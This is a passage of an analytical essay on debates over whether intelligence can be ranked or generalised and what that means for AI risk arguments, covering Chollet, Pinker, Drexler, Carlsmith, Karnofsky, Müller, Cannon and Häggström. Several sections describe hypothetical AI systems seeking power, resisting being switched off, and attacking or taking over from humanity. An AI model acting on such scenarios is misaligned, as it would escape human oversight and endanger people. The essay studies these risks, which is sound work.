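Yudkowsky replied that the same argument would wrongly rule out humans becoming far more capable than chimpanzees, which also depend on their bodies and surroundings. He argued that the limits of brilliant people are weak evidence about the limits of machines, because all human brains, including Einstein's, have much the same design and size. He also pointed to AlphaGo Zero, a program that DeepMind had just announced. It started with only the rules of Go and surpassed all human knowledge of the game after three days of playing against itself.

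The chimpanzee comparison shows that a large gap between minds is possible, and nothing in Chollet's argument answers it well. The Go example proves less, because Go has complete, simple rules, so a computer can generate as much experience as it needs without contact with the outside world. It can't learn biology or politics through self-play in that way. Yudkowsky acknowledged that his point "could perhaps be counterargued", and this difference is the obvious place to start.

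The computer scientist Boaz Barak expected to dislike Chollet's essay but agreed with parts of it. He accepted that intelligence alone has rarely given individuals much influence, and he disliked the focus on "intelligence" in arguments about risk. He thought Chollet was wrong, though, to say that science advances at a steady pace, since scientists use each advance to make further ones. He also expected a large simulated population of even average people, running fast, to speed up discovery. Barak still saw a real chance that people would create a technology that destroys them. His reason, which doesn't rely on a scale of intelligence, was that we already deploy systems whose behaviour we can't predict.

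### Einstein at a thousand times the speed

In June 2022, Pinker and Aaronson argued over whether "general intelligence" means anything, and Aaronson (2022) published the exchange as *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* Pinker now defined intelligence as "the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment". He concluded that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, and that there would be no superintelligence, "just better and better gadgets".

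Aaronson admitted that he had no principled definition of general intelligence or superintelligence, and instead gave the example of an AI that says whatever Albert Einstein would have said but thinks a thousand times faster. Given the physics of 1904, he argued, it would discover special relativity within hours and general relativity a few days later. If it were joined by equally fast versions of John von Neumann, Jane Austen and Pinker himself, with thousands of copies of each, together they would soon be the leading intellectual force on Earth. Aaronson thought anyone would call that superintelligence, so whether it can be built is no longer a philosophical question but an engineering one.

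Pinker answered that "in many areas Einstein was no Einstein", and cited Einstein's views on quantum physics and his call for a world government. He also argued that a thousandfold speed-up would barely help, because the number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity. Aaronson responded, convincingly, that his example starts with Einstein's talent for knowing where to look and then adds the speed. Pinker's remark about Einstein's weak areas is fair, but Aaronson's example includes more than one genius for that reason.

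The exchange continued in July in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!* The writer Sarah Constantin had asked why Pinker, who defends the general factor g in humans, would not extend it to machines. He replied that g is irrelevant to AI because it only measures differences among people. He compared it to an overall rating for cars, much as Shalizi had. He added that if high IQ scores amounted to superintelligence, computers would have had it since the 1970s, when a few lines of code could recall strings of digits better than anyone.

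Pinker's point here is sound, and the two positions are consistent. He was less consistent about superintelligence itself. He compared it to Superman's "superpower", which we can define and would recognise on sight, although no single physiology produces flight, X-ray vision and great strength together. Aaronson noticed that Pinker had seemed to be calling the idea incoherent, and was now claiming that nothing like it would ever exist. Pinker replied that by "incoherent" he had meant that the word matches no actual phenomenon. Aaronson pointed out that a nineteenth-century sceptic could have said the same about a single device for talking to friends, playing music, keeping a calendar and doing difficult sums.

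### Thinking without experiments

Kelly's critics gave the least attention to his last claim, although it may be his best. He used the word "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. No amount of thought will reveal how cells age, because someone has to run the experiments, and cells grow at their own speed. Simulations help, but they run fast only because they leave things out, and people have to check them against reality. Pinker likewise told Aaronson that making scientists a thousand times faster would not speed up science by as much.

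Felten said only that superintelligence could exist even if the claim were true. He was right, but a superintelligence that had to wait years for its results would pose a different kind of danger from one that didn't. Aaronson conceded the point in his own example, where the fast Einstein has to wait "an excruciatingly long subjective time" for human physicists to report back.

Yudkowsky came closest to an answer in his reply to Chollet, where he imagined AI researchers who think a thousand times faster and have access to computers but not to new experiments in physics or biology. He guessed that AI research might advance only 50 times faster. By Thorstad's bottleneck arithmetic, the same researchers would only about double the pace of a field where half the time is spent waiting for cells to grow. Kelly's objection is therefore a weak argument against an explosion in software, but a strong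 one against expecting a cure for cancer to follow within days.

It also doesn't settle how dangerous such a system would be, because some ways of doing harm need no new science. Kelly didn't claim otherwise. He was writing about progress and didn't ask how much a hostile system could achieve with existing knowledge.

### Chollet's rounder ball

By 2024, Chollet was using "general intelligence" in a positive sense. In *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that evolution had hard-wired human behaviour for only part of life because the world keeps changing. "Instead, we have general intelligence," he said, meaning the ability to master any new problem quickly from very little data. He argued that a language model that memorises more solutions becomes more skilful but no more intelligent. He had designed a set of puzzles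 called ARC to test for this difference.

These remarks seem to reverse the position of Chollet's 2017 essay, though he had taken a middle position in 2019, when he wrote that human intelligence is general only "in a limited sense". A human who can quickly master new problems is much like the human in Yudkowsky's ordering, who can handle more worlds than Laplace's rule can. Chollet's premise had changed, but he didn't credit the essay's critics in these remarks, and years of work on measuring machine intelligence could also explain the change.

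Chollet still doubted that intelligence could rise indefinitely. In March 2026, in posts quoted in the economist Noah Smith's newsletter Noahpinion, he called intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". On this view, intelligence measures how well a mind turns information into skill, and no mind can extract more than the information contains. He compared raising it to "making the ball rounder", which leaves little to improve once the ball is nearly round. Yudkowsky's coin illustrates the limit. If a coin lands heads 73% of the time and its flips have no other pattern, no predictor can be right more than 73% of the time in the long run.

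Chollet thought clever people were close enough to the limit that further gains would be small. It is easy to accept that a limit exists, but the example of a coin doesn't show where it lies or how much pattern in biology or human behaviour people have missed. Smith's article mentions that AI has disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which mathematicians had failed to settle for 87 years. That suggests there was plenty left to find in mathematics, although an AI might have found it through speed and memory without being any better at learning from little data.

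Chollet's definition puts speed, memory and perfect recall outside intelligence. He granted that machines will have these advantages, but said people can mostly get them from external tools. Smith disagreed, because people who work together have to fit what they know into conversation, while a machine can hold a vast, diffuse pattern all at once. He also pointed out that companies can copy AI systems but not people. If Smith is right, a machine could be only slightly more intelligent than a human in Chollet's sense and still far outperform people.

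### General or universal

The dispute over whether intelligence can be general returned in December 2025. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was leaving Meta, said on a podcast that general intelligence was "complete BS", The Decoder reported. He argued that humans only seem general to themselves, and that they are terrible at chess compared with computers because they can't hold enough possible moves in memory. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence.

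Hassabis granted that the no-free-lunch theorem matters in practice, since any finite system has to specialise somewhat in the kind of data it learns from. But he called brains "extremely general", because in theory their architecture can learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He also found it amazing that people whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess.

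LeCun responded at length in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote. The paper argues that with finite time and memory, humans can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. The arithmetic supports this. Ten on-off switches have 1,024 settings, so there are 2^1,024 different rules for turning a lamp on or off according to the settings, a number with 309 digits. Nearly all of these rules have no pattern, so the only way to learn one is to memorise it setting by setting.

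Hassabis and LeCun each picked a standard that suited his conclusion. Hassabis's standard would also count a 1980s home computer as general if it had unlimited time and memory, so the standard can't separate a clever system from a stupid one. Nothing could be general by LeCun's standard, because it includes rules without patterns, which are of no use to anyone. Yudkowsky's ordering measured how many of the problems that actually arise a system can learn to solve in a reasonable time, and neither standard measures that.

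Hassabis and LeCun have sometimes been closer in their forecasts than in their language. In January 2026, Fortune reported from Davos that both thought large language models were not a path to human-level intelligence. Later that year Hassabis said humanity was "standing in the foothills of the singularity" and that AGI was possible within five years, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity* (2026). LeCun has called predictions of AGI within a year or two "completely delusional".

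Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI as a goal with "superhuman adaptable intelligence". They define this as a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't. They expect it to consist of specialists, and write that the AI that folds proteins should not be the one that folds laundry. But a system that meets their definition would, after some training, be Good's ultraintelligent machine, so dropping the word "general" doesn't remove the ability that worried people. Specialisation also offers little protection, because the paper recommends combining specialists into larger systems where necessary.

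Like Pinker, LeCun says that being intelligent doesn't make something want to dominate. This is his reason for not fearing such systems, and it has nothing to do with specialisation.

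## 2018 to 2022: Risk arguments built on agency, power and numbers

While Kelly and Pinker were telling the public that "smarter than humans" is a confused idea, several people worried about AI risk were taking the phrase out of their own arguments. They argued instead that the danger came from things such as a few specific skills, an effect on the world that nobody could stop, the ability to make and carry out plans, or sheer numbers. Some said they were responding to the objection that intelligence is not one thing, while others had different reasons. Some of the new terms had the same weakness as the old one.

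### A few dangerous skills

In the post *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, the AI risk researcher Kaj Sotala (2018) argued that people worry about superintelligence because it is assumed to have whatever abilities it takes to seize control of the world. He said that a system with only those abilities would be just as worrying. He called them "crucial capabilities" and concentrated on social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare. The book chapter that the post summarises, *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, adds that these capabilities could emerge anywhere between narrow AI and full superintelligence.

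Sotala described a common criticism, that superintelligence is no worry because intelligence isn't "unidimensional", and replied that an AI needs to be ahead only in the dimensions "we care about". This changes the argument's premise, which now depends on which skills are enough for a catastrophe. Bostrom had also split ability into separate superpowers, but he relied on self-improvement to supply the ones an AI lacked, while Sotala's system can do without them.

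How much skill an AI needs to pose a major threat depends on the rest of the world. Its ability to design a pathogen is a major threat only if it exceeds people's ability to defend against one. Sometimes an AI needs no unusual skill, since anyone who controls a nuclear arsenal could start a world war with ordinary human intelligence.

Sotala also thought that an AI might attack long before it was likely to win. An AI might have a 10% chance of taking over today and a 60% chance in two years, but face a 90% chance that a rival AI will have taken over by then. Waiting would leave it with a 6% chance, so it does better to act now. Sotala therefore counted attacks that kill ten million people or more as catastrophes, even if the AI never gains control.

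Manipulation also combines several skills, such as fluency, patience and knowledge of people, so the problem of ranking recurs on a smaller scale. It matters less there because researchers can test whether a system persuades people without first agreeing on what persuasiveness is. AI companies later based safety rules on lists much like Sotala's.

### Effects instead of abilities

Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, a funder of research on AI risk, had proposed the term "transformative AI" in 2016 for AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The term could apply to systems that lack many human abilities. His colleague Ajeya Cotra used it in a 2020 forecast, which compared the computing power available for training AI with estimates of the amount needed, based on the human brain.

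Andrew Critch and David Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, defined a more alarming category. An AI technology is "prepotent" if deploying it would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has, and no group of humans could then stop or reverse the transformation, even if everyone in the group agreed to try. They suggested three capabilities that might each be enough:

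- **Technological autonomy.** The system does science and engineering better than the world's leading experts combined.
- **Replication speed.** The system copies itself and uses up resources too quickly for people to intervene.
- **Social acumen.** The system persuades nations to give up control of their resources.

To illustrate replication speed, they used the comparison of a virus that kills a large animal. The virus isn't more intelligent than the animal in any natural sense, but it only has to solve the narrow problem of getting past the immune system.

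Critch and Krueger gave two reasons for avoiding the term "superintelligence". The first was that its definition requires skills that a system could lack and still be dangerous. This is close to the point behind "no ranking", although they did not present it as a reply to critics. The second reason, unrelated to the objection, was that they wanted to assume as little as possible, and Bostrom's case that a superintelligence would be unstoppable seemed to assume that it behaves like a rational agent.

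Definitions based on effects avoid the objection because they don't mention intelligence, but they don't explain why anyone should expect those effects. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, complained that a transformation of this kind is "the result, not the cause". The same is true of prepotence. Critch and Krueger illustrate social acumen with the part that Hitler's speeches played in bringing about the Holocaust. That shows that persuasion can help cause a catastrophe, but Hitler also had a party and an army, and other countries defeated him. Whether an AI's persuasion would be unstoppable is a separate question, which the definition doesn't help to answer.

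### Services without a mind

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, accepted that AI would reach superhuman levels but doubted that it would come as a single mind with goals. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) described a future of "comprehensive AI services", in which many systems each perform a limited task, such as translating, designing aircraft or developing new services. A translation system might need to know a great deal about history, psychology and chemistry, but it would use that knowledge only to translate.

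He thought this could still lead to an intelligence explosion. If AI can eventually automate any human task, it can automate the tasks that make up AI research, such as designing chips and testing algorithms. The research system as a whole would improve, without any part of it needing to be good at everything or to rewrite itself.

Drexler wrote that the habit of picturing an intelligence explosion as the work of self-improving agents had encouraged "skepticism and complacency", and he cited the sceptics Chollet and Kelly in footnotes. In effect, he accepted that ability comes in many parts but denied that this makes rapid progress unlikely.

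Drexler also objected that the word "superintelligence" conflates learning with competence. People call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for performing well. If a drug stopped an expert from forming new long-term memories, we would still recognise the expert's intelligence. AI developers routinely separate the two by training a system and then releasing a version that no longer changes. Drexler, who expected superhuman AI, was making a form of the "shifting meaning" objection. He drew the distinction for the sake of safety, because engineers can test a fixed system with a limited task far more easily than one that keeps learning.

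The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Book Review* (2019), found the idea so sensible that he was worried he hadn't thought of it earlier. But he doubted that agency, the capacity to pursue goals by making and carrying out plans, can be separated from thinking. People decide which books to read and which part of a problem to try first, and a system that makes such choices well may outperform one that doesn't.

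The pseudonymous writer Gwern had already argued this at length in 2016, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. He was answering Karnofsky's earlier proposal that advanced AI could work like a map application, which suggests routes and leaves the driving to people. Gwern's economic argument was that people become the bottleneck. If a human supervisor accounts for half the time each trade takes, a better trading program can at most double the speed. He also argued that a system gives better answers when it can choose what to look at, how long to compute and which data to collect, all of which are actions. He added a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can always choose to only answer questions.

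As Gwern said, the proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when to stop acting. A bigger problem is that "agent" covers very different things here. A program that decides which part of a photograph to examine makes a choice, but that choice gives it no reason to want money or resist being switched off. Drexler's services could make such choices too. *Agenty AGI How Tempting* (2022), which compares Drexler with Gwern, notes that it uses "agent" in a slightly different way from Gwern. The economic argument doesn't have this problem, because it is about removing people from decisions that affect the world.

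Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, made the best case against Drexler in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). He argued that many tasks don't divide neatly. Writing his reply, for example, required him to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, draw on everything else he knew, and revise the impression as he wrote. It is hard to see how one service could do the understanding and another the writing. Ngo thought that modules humans can specify and understand would lose to ones a system learns for itself, though he didn't object to modules as such.

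Ngo also expected AI to replace the people working between the services. A company has little reason to keep a chief executive who can't improve on one AI's strategic advice or on how another AI carries it out. Removing these people would leave one large system making decisions, perhaps with an instruction to maximise shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous.

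Later developments gave both sides some support. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* points out that Drexler's report did not discuss foundation models, large models that developers train once and then adapt to many tasks, but credits him with foreseeing millions of AIs rather than one huge unified system. Companies now run such models as agents that plan and carry out long tasks, as Gwern and Ngo expected. But users mostly start these agents on a particular job, so the agents are closer to services than to minds with lasting aims of their own. Drexler has kept to his view, and in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025) he blamed the opposite one on intuitions based on evolved minds.

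### Tasks that nobody trained for

In *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020), Ngo, like Legg, took intelligence to be the ability to do well at a broad range of tasks. He distinguished two ways a system could acquire it. Developers could train the system separately for each task, or the system could learn to handle new tasks with little or no special training by generalising from what it has already learned.

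The second way matters most for jobs with little training data. Developers can give a system millions of translated sentences, but nobody has millions of examples of running a large company for ten years. An AI chief executive would have to apply what it had learned from other tasks.

Ngo's distinction is a good reply to the claim that there is no single thing to improve. A system that gets better at generalising should get better at many tasks at once, even if its abilities have many parts. Ngo didn't introduce generalisation to escape the objection, though, and he continued to describe the danger as creating a "second species" more intelligent than humans.

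In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, he later observed that AIs had solved several of the field's "grand challenges", including chess, with far less generality than people had expected. This weakens the case for relying on narrowness for safety, because a dangerous task might also need less generality than it seems to.

### Carlsmith's three properties

Carlsmith, who also worked at Open Philanthropy, said he wanted to respond to objections raised since the early work on AI risk, including those from Pinker and Drexler. He used "intelligence" only as a label for a loose cluster of abilities such as planning, learning and communicating. In a footnote he granted that it is "highly multi-dimensional". He didn't think this prevents comparison, because houses differ in many ways too and a mansion can still be better to live in than a shack. He invited readers who disagreed to replace the word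 with the list of abilities.

For more on the objection, he referred readers to *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (2017), a parody by Ben Garfinkel and colleagues. It argues that no machine can be larger than a human, because "largeness" might mean height, weight or volume, and any machine will be larger on some measures and smaller on others. This is the same point as in Felten's example of baseball players.

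The footnote answers "no ranking", but Carlsmith's main argument hardly needs the answer, because it uses three narrower properties:

- **Advanced capability.** The system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion.
- **Agentic planning.** It makes and carries out plans, in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world.
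- **Strategic awareness.** Those models are good enough to show what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people, for example by preventing them from switching the system off.

The Go program AlphaGo has agentic planning but no strategic awareness, because its model of the world covers only the board. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request doesn't count as a planner if it isn't using the plan to pursue an objective. In reply to Drexler, Carlsmith allowed a planner to consist of many interacting parts, none of which plans by itself.

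Carlsmith combined the three because power is useful for almost any objective. A system that can plan and understands this has an incentive to gain power and keep it. He contrasted this with a nuclear accident, in which contamination spreads and is hard to clean up but does not resist the cleanup.

The argument has six premises, all about the period up to 2070. Carlsmith gave each one a probability, assuming that the earlier premises are true.

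| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build systems with all three properties | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
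| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, one that drastically reduces what humanity's future could be worth | 95% | 5.1% |

He rounded the result to 5%. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. He did not claim much precision, and reported that low and high guesses for the premises gave estimates from about 1% to about 40%.

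Carlsmith's 20% doubt about the second premise in the table came mainly from the possibility that planning and strategic awareness aren't very useful, perhaps because collections of specialised systems, Drexler's alternative, do the work instead. Without that doubt, his final estimate would be 6.4% instead of 5.1%. Among the later premises, his largest doubts were about whether developers can prevent power-seeking and whether society can contain it, and neither question depends on what intelligence is.

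Anyone who now takes the first two premises as settled and keeps Carlsmith's other numbers gets about 10%. Those numbers might change, however, because he took into account that researchers could have fifty years to work on the problem when he gave the third premise 40%.

Multiplying premises can also mislead. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* objects that the list treats catastrophe as the outcome that needs many steps, which may bias people towards low estimates. One could instead list the steps needed for safety. If there are five, each with an 80% chance given that the earlier ones happen, the chance of all five is only 33%. Carlsmith had warned that the number of premises can affect the answer, and offered shorter and reversed versions, but he made his probabilities agree across them, so they aren't an independent check.

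Philosophers have since treated this as a standard form of the risk argument. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed two influential arguments for catastrophic risk, the first of which was about power-seeking.

### Three hundred million colleagues

In *AI Could Defeat All of Us Combined* (2022), Karnofsky argued that AI systems no more capable than people could still defeat humanity if there were enough of them and they worked together. He left superintelligence out of the argument to show that the danger doesn't depend on it.

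Human-level AI systems could be numerous because training a model takes far more computing than running a copy of it. Suppose that training a human-level model takes 10^30 computing operations and that running one copy takes 10^14 operations a second. A year has about 32 million seconds, so one copy uses about 3.2 × 10^21 operations a year. The computing power used to train the model could run about 300 million copies for a year.

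This is a strong reply to critics who think the risk argument needs a godlike mind, but a weaker one to those who say minds can't be ranked, because the term "human-level" puts people and machines back on one scale. A machine that scores 9 for programming and 2 for persuasion doesn't become persuasive when someone makes 300 million copies of it. The copies also amount to what Bostrom called a collective superintelligence, so the move from superintelligence to large numbers is partly a change of wording.

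*Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario* raises the more practical difficulty that Karnofsky's scenario, in which hundreds of millions of AIs do research and then turn on their employer, seems to leave out geopolitics. Real events would probably be messier. For example, rival governments might each have such a population of AIs, and the populations might not cooperate.

### Is agency one thing?

Critics can ask whether agency is one thing, just as they asked about intelligence. Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI at the research group AI Impacts, did so in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). She accepted that developers are under pressure to build goal-directed systems because they are useful. But she argued that "goal-directed" is vague, and that the kind of goal-directedness customers will pay for may not be the kind that makes a system try to control the world.

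This is the "shifting meaning" objection applied to the word "agent". A program might book a trip, notice that an airline has cancelled a flight and find another. People would buy it because it pursues a goal and makes plans, but nothing in this description implies that it would resist being switched off to protect the booking. Anyone who argues from "people will build agents" to "agents will seek power" needs to show that both claims are about the same sort of agent.

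This criticism applies less to Carlsmith's argument than to most, because he required strategic awareness as well as planning and treated power-seeking as a separate premise that might be false. He also admitted that confusion about agency was one of the most likely ways his argument could mislead. He mentioned that Grace often uses the example of a fire, which meets many proposed definitions of an agent because it reliably brings about a certain outcome, although it does not plan.

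Even writers who restate his argument don't always keep the same properties. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) sets his strategic awareness beside "situational awareness", meaning that a system knows it is an AI and whether it is in training or in use. A system could know both without knowing how to gain power.

Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), gave up on a single scale and described agents along four dimensions:

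- **Autonomy** is how far the agent can act without people directing it.
- **Efficacy** is how much it can affect its surroundings.
- **Goal complexity** is how complicated the goals are that it can pursue.
- **Generality** is the range of roles and tasks in which it works well.

On this account, a self-driving car might score high on autonomy and low on generality, while a chatbot that only answers questions might be the reverse, so neither is simply "more of an agent" than the other.

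The individual dimensions aren't settled either. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) compares 21 scholarly works on agentic AI and finds that they list different attributes. Only nine include the ability to coordinate with other agents. Some use a textbook definition under which a system is less autonomous the more it relies on its designer's knowledge instead of its own experience. By that definition, a hand-written program that trades shares unsupervised for a year has little autonomy, although most people worried about AI risk would say it has a lot.

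So ranking systems by agency raises the same problem as ranking them by intelligence. This does limited damage to Carlsmith's argument, because he never claims that one system has more agency than another. He considers whether a system has particular features, which an AI can have even if nobody can place it on a scale. The shifting meaning of "agency" is a more serious problem, because the features that make agents useful might come without the ones that make them dangerous.

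The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, based a policy proposal on the idea that such features can occur separately. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he treated autonomy, generality and intelligence as three separate properties, and proposed that developers not build systems that have all three at a high level. They could still build systems that are strong in one or two, such as a program that excels at predicting the shapes of proteins but isn't general and doesn't act on its own. Aguirre wanted to keep useful tools while avoiding uncontrollable ones. He wasn't trying to answer critics of "intelligence", but his proposal depends on their claim that a system can have some abilities without others.

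But people can combine these properties afterwards. A simple program that acts on its own could send questions to a highly capable general model and carry out the answers. Together they might have all three properties, even though neither does alone. Ngo had made a similar point in 2019 about the system that would coordinate Drexler's services. A person can also supply the goals and the plans, and Drexler listed help for "bad actors" among the risks of a world without dangerous AI agents.

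## 2021: The charge that the risk argument uses two meanings of intelligence

In 2021, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argued that the usual case for AI risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. It needs one kind of intelligence to show that AI would escape human control, and a different kind to show that its goals could be bad. If they are right, the argument fails even though both of its premises are true. Grace made a similar complaint in 2022 about "goal-directed", which can change meaning from one premise to the next.

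### Counting sand on Boracay

The premise about goals comes from Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), where he called it the orthogonality thesis. Under this thesis, nearly any level of intelligence could, in principle, go with nearly any final goal. (Orthogonal lines are at right angles, like the two axes of a graph.) A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is a step towards something else. A brilliant AI might want only to count the grains of sand on Boracay, or to make as many paperclips as possible. Bostrom allowed a few exceptions. For example, a very simple system couldn't hold a very complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

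Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", much as Legg, Hutter and Yudkowsky had. He distinguished it from rationality, which some philosophers think requires sensible goals. The philosopher Derek Parfit had imagined a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way, except that he never minds pain on a future Tuesday, so he would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache next Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom took no position on that, but pointed out that the man could still be an excellent planner. An AI might likewise plan very well but lack whatever it takes to grasp moral truths, if there are any.

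Other proponents knew that the word could mislead. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, which defends a narrower version of the thesis, Stuart Armstrong wrote that "intelligence" has too many connotations and that "efficiency" would be a better term. He kept "intelligence" because it was well established.

### Two premises, two meanings

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstructed the argument like this:

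1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and humans could not control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to humanity.

Müller and Cannon thought the first premise requires *general* intelligence, because Bostrom's 2014 book defines a superintelligence as far better than humans in virtually all domains of interest. People can question their own goals. For example, someone whose parents taught him to count sand may decide one day that he is wasting his life. A system that is better than people at practically everything should be better at this too. The second premise requires only *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to find ways to reach a given goal. A defender could reply that general intelligence includes the instrumental kind. Müller and Cannon answered that the orthogonality thesis would then cover only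 the instrumental part of the machine's mind, and the rest might still change the machine's goals.

Müller and Cannon tried to repair the argument by using one meaning of intelligence throughout. If both premises refer to general intelligence, a defender has to explain why the machine would keep a terrible goal. The machine might be unable to reflect on its goals, might be able to but never do so, might reflect on them but never revise them, or might revise them but not act on the change. They rejected all four explanations because people do sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly.

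Müller and Cannon saw no reason to expect a loss of control if both premises refer to instrumental intelligence. Chess and Go programs are already superhuman, but they have no information about anything beyond the board. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro had imagined a chess computer that works out that it would win more often with more electricity and nobody to switch it off. Müller and Cannon replied that such a machine is considering what is relevant outside the game, which they took to be a mark of general intelligence. They compared a foot soldier, who finds good ways to follow orders, with a general, who may decide to lose a battle to win the war. They asked why a machine that can consider its electricity supply would not also consider its own goals.

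They illustrated this with an imaginary program, AlphaGo+++. The risk argument requires it to realise that it can't win at Go if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. Yet it must never realise that "Some things are more important than me winning at Go". They found it arbitrary to allow the first two realisations but not the third.

The argument could also be repaired by adding one of two assumptions. The first is that no goal is better than any other, so reflecting on goals would reveal nothing. Müller and Cannon objected that human extinction would then be bad only by the standards of the person giving the warning, and that nobody had stated or defended this assumption. The second is that a machine might see that its goal is wrong and not care. They accepted that this was possible but thought it needed its own defence, since philosophers have long disputed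 whether a person can know what is right without being moved to do it. They concluded that no sound argument for existential risk from superintelligence existed yet, though instrumental AI could still do great damage.

### Häggström's reply

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström replied within months in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). He argued that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises, because he could hardly think of any aspect of intelligence that doesn't serve some goal.

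He took the four explanations in turn. By definition, a superintelligence must be able to reflect on its goals. It must also act on whatever goals it has, because an AI's goal is what it acts towards. How often it would reflect is an open question, but he expected it to revise its final goal very rarely, because it would judge any new goal by its current one. For example, a paperclip maximiser might consider switching to the preservation of ecosystems. Keeping its goal would produce a million paperclips, while switching would produce a thousand paperclips and a thriving rainforest. The rainforest has no value under its current goal, so it keeps that goal.

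Häggström gave an exception in which a paperclip maximiser would change its goal. A more powerful AI might threaten to destroy every paperclip unless the maximiser adopts a new goal, and promise a permanent heap of 10^17 paperclips if it does. The maximiser switches because that produces more paperclips. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, had used such cases against a strong version of the thesis, that intelligence and goals can combine freely in every environment. The cases don't affect the weak version, that nearly any combination can exist in at least one environment.

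In the AlphaGo+++ example, Häggström distinguished between being able to consider a thought and believing it. Greater intelligence makes a mind less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese. If "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", it is false that keeping a promise is better than breaking it when both lead to the same number of wins. If "better" refers to another standard, such as the Ten Commandments, the program can recognize that killing everyone violates that standard and still do it, because its only goal is to win at Go.

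He admitted that his argument is weakened by the possibility that objective moral truths exist, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that anyone who knows them must act on them. He called this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". If all three claims hold, the paperclip maximiser would give up its goal, and his argument that goals are stable would have assumed what it set out to prove. He doubted that they do, and concluded that the combination lowers the risk without removing it. Even if they do hold, people might not be safe, because an objective morality that valued only pleasure might require replacing human brains with something that feels more pleasure.

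The first and last parts of that combination each have respectable support. Leonard Dung cites a 2020 survey in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, his 2024 reply to Müller and Cannon. About 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics leaned towards the view that there are objective moral truths, and about 41% leaned towards the view that sincere moral judgements motivate the people who make them. If the two opinions were independent, about 27% would hold both. The real figure is probably lower, since Dung thinks people who hold the first are less likely to hold the second.

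### The unmoved philosopher

A hypothetical system reasons about ethics as well as any philosopher. It writes excellent papers, gives wise advice and can explain exactly why nobody should turn people into paperclips. But its only final goal is to make paperclips, and it keeps making them.

This system can think every thought on Müller and Cannon's list, so it has the kind of intelligence that they say the first premise needs. Their charge therefore succeeds only if such a system is impossible or too unlikely to matter. People sometimes change their goals, but this shows only that a general intelligence can do so. A system could be able to question a goal without being disposed to change it, just as a chess grandmaster can use the same skill to find the best move and the move that loses fastest, but has no inclination to play the losing one.

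Müller and Cannon conflated considering a moral claim with being moved by it in *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*, the post that presented their paper on the forum LessWrong. One of them wrote that, on their interpretation, the orthogonality thesis rules out even considering whether a world of pleasure is better than a world of pain. A reader replied that agents can consider whatever propositions they like without being "moved by them". The reader was right, and Dung later made the same point at length. Some philosophers would deny that the paperclip maker sincerely judges killing to be wrong, since it isn't motivated to stop. Dung responds that these philosophers are only refusing to call its statements moral judgements, which doesn't prevent the machine from killing people.

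The example poses more of a problem for Häggström's picture of a machine that scores everything, including changes to its goal, by one fixed standard. He granted that people may not have final goals at all, and an AI could be just as muddled. Its goals might then shift as it reflects. Müller and Cannon assumed in the LessWrong discussion that the results of reflection would not be random. They need a stronger assumption, because goals could change in a regular way and still get worse. Another reader pointed out that a machine could reflect too late, and realise that Go doesn't matter after it has already destroyed all life.

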